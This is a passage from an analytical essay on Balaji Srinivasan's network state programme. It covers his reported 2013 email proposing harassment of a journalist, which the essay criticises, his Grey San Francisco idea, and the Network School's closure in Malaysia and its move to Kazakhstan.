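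The most direct evidence of a connection between Srinivasan and Yarvin is an email Srinivasan sent him in 2013, after TechCrunch published an article about links between neoreactionaries and Silicon Valley. Srinivasan told Yarvin that they could not let that kind of story gain traction. If things got "hot", he wrote, it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter". He suggested that this audience could publish the reporter's private information and send damaging stories to the reporter's friends, contacts and advertisers.

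The New York Times reported the email in February 2021, in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021). Srinivasan did not respond when Business Insider asked him about it. The passage includes no report that anyone acted on his suggestion. It shows that Srinivasan was on familiar terms with Yarvin and saw neoreactionary readers as potentially useful against a journalist, but not that he agreed with them about government. The suggestion was ugly, and it contradicts one of the best ideas in his book, the guild that would protect its members from online mobs.

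### Could a Grey San Francisco be voluntary?

Srinivasan answers the charge of authoritarianism by appealing to consent, peaceful means and a choice of many societies. In From the New World's *The Network State Review Part 1*, a supporter makes the moral case, reading the book as a defence of "sacred experiments" and judging Srinivasan more important as a moral thinker than as a technical one.

Srinivasan also has a more peaceful answer to hostile journalists than the one he suggested in 2013. In *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media* (Srinivasan and Torenberg, 2025), a conversation with the podcast host Erik Torenberg, he argued that the collapse of newspapers' business model had led to clickbait and politically slanted coverage. He advised technology companies to speak to the public directly and to use cryptography to verify information. Newspapers might lose readers as a result, but they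 could still publish whatever they liked.

These answers are a much better defence of the book than of the San Francisco proposal. A single building could meet the book's standard of consent if Greys bought it from a willing seller and everyone inside had chosen to live under its rules. A whole neighbourhood would fail that standard because the people already living there never agreed to join. San Francisco had about 800,000 residents in 2023, so even the 50,000 marchers Srinivasan hoped for would be about 6% of the city.

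If the Greys won an election, they would have the support of a majority at most, which is the "51% democracy" that Srinivasan thinks inferior to a society everyone has chosen. He could reply that Blues also govern San Francisco without unanimous consent, and that Greys have as much right as anyone to try to replace them. This is a good defence of running for office, but it relies on the authority of elections, which his theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

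It also doesn't justify what the Greys would do to the losing side. Srinivasan said that once they had pushed out all the Blues, "you'll easily win". In the book, people move into a society because they agree with it, but this proposal would require people who disagreed to move out, which would help the Greys keep control. A long-term tenant could lose a cheap flat and a circle of friends because of someone else's experiment.

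One of Srinivasan's listeners, artlu99, enjoyed the first episode and looked forward to the second, but found the idea of wearing grey shirts with patches "horrible and inconsistent with all my ideals".

### Who supports the programme?

Srinivasan has powerful admirers, though it is often unclear which of his ideas they support. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in a blurb for the book that Srinivasan had the "highest rate of output per minute of good new ideas" of anyone he had met. His firm still gives Srinivasan an audience, most recently by republishing an episode of his podcast as a16z's *Balaji & Benedict Evans* (2026). Andreessen strongly supports Srinivasan personally, but praising his ideas in general doesn't commit Andreessen to founding countries or taking over cities.

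Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, invested in a venture fund that Srinivasan launched in December 2023. He may share Srinivasan's politics, but he may also have invested only to earn a return. Tan's support is more political, because he has linked his own organisation to the network state and campaigns to change a city government. But Duran's article quotes neither Tan nor Andreessen endorsing a ban on Blues.

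The technology industry's politics have changed since 2021, when the economist Noah Smith, a friend of Srinivasan, defended the industry in Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*. Smith pointed out that technology leaders had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Trump from their platforms. By 2024 Srinivasan and Torenberg were discussing Silicon Valley's move to the right. But moving to the right is different from seeking exit. David Sacks, whom Duran calls a main voice behind the San Francisco recalls, gained influence inside the American government, which Srinivasan's book advises people to leave behind. By December 2025 he was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

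Critics also disagree about how developed the programme is. In *The Tech Barons have a blueprint drawn in crayon*, Karpf argues that people should take *The Network State* seriously if they want to know what the industry's libertarian investors hope will replace democracy, but he finds its ideas "stunningly undercooked". Rich people can do damage with a poor plan, but the gaps in this one make it less likely that they are all following the same plan.

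Duran's article and his two KQED interviews contain no evidence that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google share Srinivasan's programme. In the 2026 interview, Duran mentions OpenAI's Sam Altman only to doubt his prediction that AI will make everyone rich. Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, comes closest to an exception, since Duran wrote in 2024 that Musk regularly boosted Srinivasan on X. But promoting someone's posts is weak evidence of wanting to found new countries, and Duran also says that Musk owes much of his fortune to government contracts.

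## What happened when Srinivasan and others tried to build such communities?

In September 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School in a hotel on a man-made island in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. The school is the closest he has come to putting his book into practice. It ran there for 22 months, until a city council revoked its business licence.

The island belongs to Forest City, which the Chinese developer Country Garden planned for 700,000 people. *No Country for Tech Bros* (Venis, 2026), an article for The Point that draws on a visit to the school, reports that only about 10,000 had moved in by 2025. Malaysia was relaunching Forest City as a special financial zone with a 5% corporate tax rate the month the school opened. Srinivasan therefore got cheap, empty buildings in a place whose owners and government badly wanted tenants.

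### Life at the school

Srinivasan announced the school as a startup society that would help its members found others, and he promised to fund the best of them. He wanted people who admired Western values, thought Asia was rising and expected the next world order to centre on the internet. This outlook is broad and quite common among people who work in cryptocurrency, whereas the book advises founders to choose a single moral rule. He also wrote that applicants would be less suitable the more they respected established institutions.

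The first course lasted 90 days. *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026) puts the intake at around 100, while Venis and the community directory NS Nodes give 128. Srinivasan expanded the course into a year-long programme in early 2025. That October the school's founding director, Jackson Steger, told visitors that about 250 people lived there and that he hoped for 1,000. The population later reached several hundred, according to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

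The book's example of a society that might deserve recognition has 100,000 members, 400 times Steger's figure. The school roughly doubled in its first year. At that rate, it would have needed almost nine more years to reach 100,000, and it would have outgrown the hotel early on.

Residents paid about $1,500 a month for a room, meals, a gym, workshops and hackathons. Ang reports that some told The Straits Times that similar programmes in Silicon Valley or the United Arab Emirates cost three to five times as much. The motto was "earn, burn and learn", with "burn" meaning exercise. Early accounts described coding in the morning and afternoon talks on subjects such as Japan's Meiji Restoration. Members could win cryptocurrency for small tasks, such as cutting clips from Srinivasan's podcast or reviewing Peter Thiel's books. The Star's *Techno-utopia rises in Malaysia's US$100bil Forest City flop*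 (2025) describes entrepreneurs building software and eating Australian ribeye. Network School's website advertises daily childcare and tutoring to parents.

Residents complained about the limited nightlife and the lack of women, according to CTech. Srinivasan replied that people came to work, train and build businesses, not to party.

### Who governed it?

An argument about mould gives the clearest evidence of how Srinivasan governed. Venis obtained recordings and copies of the school's contracts from a researcher close to the school. About a month after the opening, residents confronted Srinivasan at a meeting, and several said the mould was making them ill. He replied that he wouldn't be living there if he thought it was serious, and called the worry "a social contagion, like trans stuff". One of his employees then presented a five-step plan to deal with the mould.

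Four days later he announced that the community would become a "tech tribe" specialising in run-down property. Residents had to "double opt in or opt out". Opting in meant volunteering for one, ten or a hundred hours a week; a hundred hours is more than 14 hours a day, seven days a week. A student told Venis that the full-time workers joked about getting their own fiefdoms one day, and that everyone behaved as if Srinivasan were king.

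A month into a 90-day course they had paid for, participants had to accept Srinivasan's new terms or leave, and several left. Srinivasan could say in his defence that he asked them to consent again when the terms changed, which few governments do. Leaving was easy because participants had rented furnished rooms for a few months and had homes elsewhere. The student asked Venis, "What kind of user is more locked in than a homeowner?", and the same ultimatum would be much harsher for someone who had bought a flat in the community.

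The threat of departures may also have done some good. When Venis visited a year later, he saw no mould but many dehumidifiers, and concluded that the clean-up seemed to have worked. But this kind of competition depends on newcomers finding out why earlier residents left, and the contract strictly banned talking to the mainstream media. Venis also reports allegations that Srinivasan made students sign such agreements instead of fixing the problem, and that the school expelled dissenters. Srinivasan did not respond to his questions. Rejected applicants told Venis that thousands of people were still waiting for a place, so Srinivasan had little reason to share power because a few residents were unhappy.

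### How Malaysia closed the school

Malaysia's federal government was friendly at first. On 17 April 2026 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, visited the campus, posed with Srinivasan and praised it on X. The minister deleted the post after it drew criticism, according to MalaysiaNow (2026). Srinivasan also reportedly pitched a prototype for the country's visa system that would give his residents fast-track approval and longer stays.

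The trouble began on 10 July, when the school advertised itself as being on a "man-made island near Singapore" and people online worked out that the island was in Malaysia. The same day, a pro-Palestinian group claimed on Instagram that the school was bringing in Israelis, and the Johor government soon called for a federal investigation. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and bars people who travel on Israeli passports unless they have special permission. But The Straits Times' *Network School in Forest City ordered to cease operations* (2026) explains that Israelis who also hold another country's passport may lawfully enter on that one. Srinivasan had earlier described his movement as "tech Zionism", and this now became a serious liability.

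Immigration officers inspected the school the following week and found that members had valid travel documents, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026). Srinivasan called the affair a hit job by an anti-technology political group. On the night of 16 July he said on X that he needed to meet the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Malaysiakini reported his demand under the headline *'Give us assurances or lose our capital'* (2026). By the next day the school had put a $122 million investment plan on hold, according to CNA's *Forest City’s Network School says US$122m investment plan on hold* (2026).

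He didn't get the meeting. On 20 July Gobind said that the school had followed all procedures, but that the state authorities were responsible for its business licences, MalaysiaNow reported. On 21 July the Iskandar Puteri City Council held a special meeting and ordered the school to stop operating from the next day.

The council's legal grounds were licensing and signage violations unrelated to passports. After four inspections between 12 and 20 July, it found that the company was running one unit without a business licence and using another, licensed as an office, for a different purpose. The sign outside the second unit also did not match the approved design. The council issued a stop notice for the first unit and revoked the business and advertising licences for the second.

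These breaches may well have been real, but the inspections started two days after the Instagram post, when the school had been open for almost two years. Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, replied that operating for a long time did not prove compliance, and that the authorities had acted only after verifying complaints and completing the legal process. In the same statement he spoke of national security and sovereignty, and urged agencies to check foreign organisations' funding and even the "narratives" they promote. Licensing rules gave the council the power to close the school, but political pressure is the best explanation of why it scrutinised the school so closely in July 2026. Malaysiakini's comment piece *Network School latest in long line of Forest City setbacks* also notes that the issue that caused the outcry was different from the one that led to the closure.

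In the separate passport affair, Malaysia's foreign minister said the authorities had told one person with US and Israeli citizenship to leave the country, Ang reports. The US State Department then summoned Malaysia's ambassador to explain the country's position on Israel. The expulsion is hard to reconcile with the finding that members' documents were valid, though CTech reported in late July that the investigation was still open.

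On the morning of 22 July, there was a closure notice on the Network School's main entrance, and workers had removed or covered the signs (The Straits Times, *Network School premises in Johor’s Forest City closed*, 2026). Frustrated members said they were cutting their stays short and going home (CNA, *‘Hopes dashed’*, 2026). A few days earlier, local people had told CNA that the community was good for business, but that anyone who had broken immigration law should face action.

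Srinivasan threatened to leave in order to be heard, which Hirschman thought was one way people could use exit. The threat failed partly because he was offering little. Even if the school had spent the whole $122 million, that would have been about 0.1% of the $100 billion planned for Forest City, and no Malaysian politician wanted to appear to be protecting Israelis in return for it. The threat also made it easy for the chief minister to reply that no investor was above the country's laws.

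The closure supports the book's case for scattering a community across many countries, since a scattered community would have lost only the homes of its members in Malaysia. But the council was able to close the school just by enforcing its licensing by-laws.

### The move to Kazakhstan

Srinivasan announced a new host within a day. On 22 July Kazakhstan publicised a five-year memorandum of understanding between its Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development and the school. The memorandum covers a first campus, research, support for startups and possibly a Network State Conference in 2026, according to Astana TV's *Plans to Open First Network School Campus in Kazakhstan* (2026), a report in Kazakh. Srinivasan promised his followers "expedited visas" and help moving their companies, while Astana TV reported more cautiously that the two sides will look at better ways to attract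 foreign specialists and firms.

He met Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, on 27 July and presented a plan for a technology town called Network City in the village of Burabay. According to the prime minister's website, private money will pay for everything, and the local administration and community will take part. Bektenov told state bodies to help.

The school opened in the capital, Astana, at the start of September. Astana TV's *Network School Officially Launched in Astana* (2026) reported the ceremony on 4 September, at a state centre for artificial intelligence. On 4 November President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev received Srinivasan, thanked him for helping to fund an AI film festival and gave him the Order of Dostyk (Friendship), second degree. *President Decorates Network School Founder Balaji Srinivasan* (Brynyuk, 2026) reports that the award was for his contribution to AI and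 innovation in Kazakhstan. *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch* (Kemelova, 2026) adds that they discussed partnerships with Kazakh universities and companies.

Kazakh ministers are treating the Network School as a welcome foreign business, but none of this is diplomatic recognition. To recognise it as a state, Kazakhstan would have to accept that the school had a territory and a government of its own. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do together, and a ministry can sign one with a university or a software firm. The school's members still need Kazakh visas and must obey Kazakh law, and the award honours Srinivasan personally.

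Both sides still gain from the arrangement. Kazakhstan wants to become a regional centre for AI, and the school may bring engineers, founders and investors at little cost to the state. Astana Hub, the government-backed technology park that helped launch the school, also hopes local specialists will find work and partners there. Srinivasan gets a campus, official help and a government unlikely to be embarrassed by his opinions. He may also get the beginnings of a town, though Burabay was still only a plan in July.

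Venis quotes two opposite views of the move. Joshua Dávila, a cryptocurrency researcher with ties to the school, thinks the closure may show that network states are doomed, because their supporters assume money can solve any conflict with local culture. Patri Friedman, who now invests in new cities, thinks it supports Srinivasan, since some other government will always want talented people. Friedman is right about Srinivasan himself, who had a new host within hours and, according to CTech, said several countries had offered. Exit was less useful to the members who went home, because the community they had paid to join no longer existed at the old site.

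The choice of Kazakhstan also changes the school's political risks. doc.surf's *Kassym-Jomart Tokayev*, an online biography, records criticism of Tokayev's government for restricting opposition parties and the press and suppressing protests. During mass protests in January 2022, the authorities cut off the internet across the country for days. A similar shutdown would be a disaster for a community that works and keeps its money online. An Instagram campaign is much less likely to close the school in Astana than it was in Johor. But if the president or a minister turned against the school, Srinivasan could expect less help from independent courts, newspapers or a rival party.

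Foreign members could still leave, provided the border stayed open to them. The people of Burabay already live there, and if they came to dislike Network City, they would have weaker means of stopping it than voters in a democracy do. A host with few democratic checks makes the project more secure, but also less consensual for these residents.

### The conference and the wider movement

The Network School is one part of a movement that gathers each year at Srinivasan's Network State Conference. The organisers said they expected over 8,000 people at the October 2025 meeting, at the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore. The advertised speakers included Vitalik Buterin and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong. When Venis asked people on a terrace at the venue what they thought of network states, they usually gave some version of "it's pretty cool". Most had come to Singapore for a larger cryptocurrency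 event that week, so attendance is a poor measure of how many people want to live in a network state.

Venis noticed a shift from online communities towards physical places. On stage, Noah Smith compared the movement with the Hanseatic League, the medieval alliance of trading cities around the Baltic. An audience member asked how a network state could defend itself. Srinivasan replied that even the United States could not fight China, and that network states should avoid physical conflict and look for arrangements that benefit everyone. This is sensible advice for a community with no army, but it means relying on the goodwill of armed governments.

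Three other projects are trying to obtain that goodwill in different ways.

Próspera, the private zone in Honduras, is the most developed of these communities. It got its powers from a Honduran law, which Congress repealed in 2022 and the Supreme Court declared unconstitutional in September 2024. Its backers have claimed nearly $11 billion from Honduras in international arbitration. Donald Trump endorsed Nasry Asfura, a conservative, who won the 2025 presidential election. Venis infers that the endorsement was seemingly meant to protect the zone and, with it, Thiel's investment. A friendly president could settle the dispute, but Próspera also needs Honduran law to support it through many changes of government, which investors have found much harder to secure than the original permission.

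**Praxis**, a company that wants to found a new city, is at a far earlier stage. After Trump began to talk of taking over Greenland, Praxis's founder announced an interest in building a "crypto-city" there, but the company has no site. Greenland governs most of its own affairs within the Kingdom of Denmark, and nobody can own land there privately, since the authorities grant only rights to use it. Praxis therefore could not follow Srinivasan's book and buy territory. It would need permission from the Greenlandic government, or an American takeover that most Greenlanders oppose.

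**Freedom Cities** would be new zones on federal land in the United States. Trump proposed them in his 2023 campaign. Próspera's head of growth told Venis in 2025 that supporters hoped to have legislation drafted by the end of that year, and that he had no doubt the cities would happen. Venis still described them as proposals in September 2026. A president can promote the idea and make some land available, but only Congress can exempt a city from federal statutes such as those governing drug approval.

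Friedman's investment firm, Pronomos Capital, has backed both Próspera and Praxis. He told an audience at the Network School that governments are "even more herd animals than venture capitalists" and will all want zones once they see one working. He measures success by the share of the world's people, land and income under what he calls 21st-century government. His plan would require existing states to keep handing powers to new zones, and each state would need a reason not to take those powers back.
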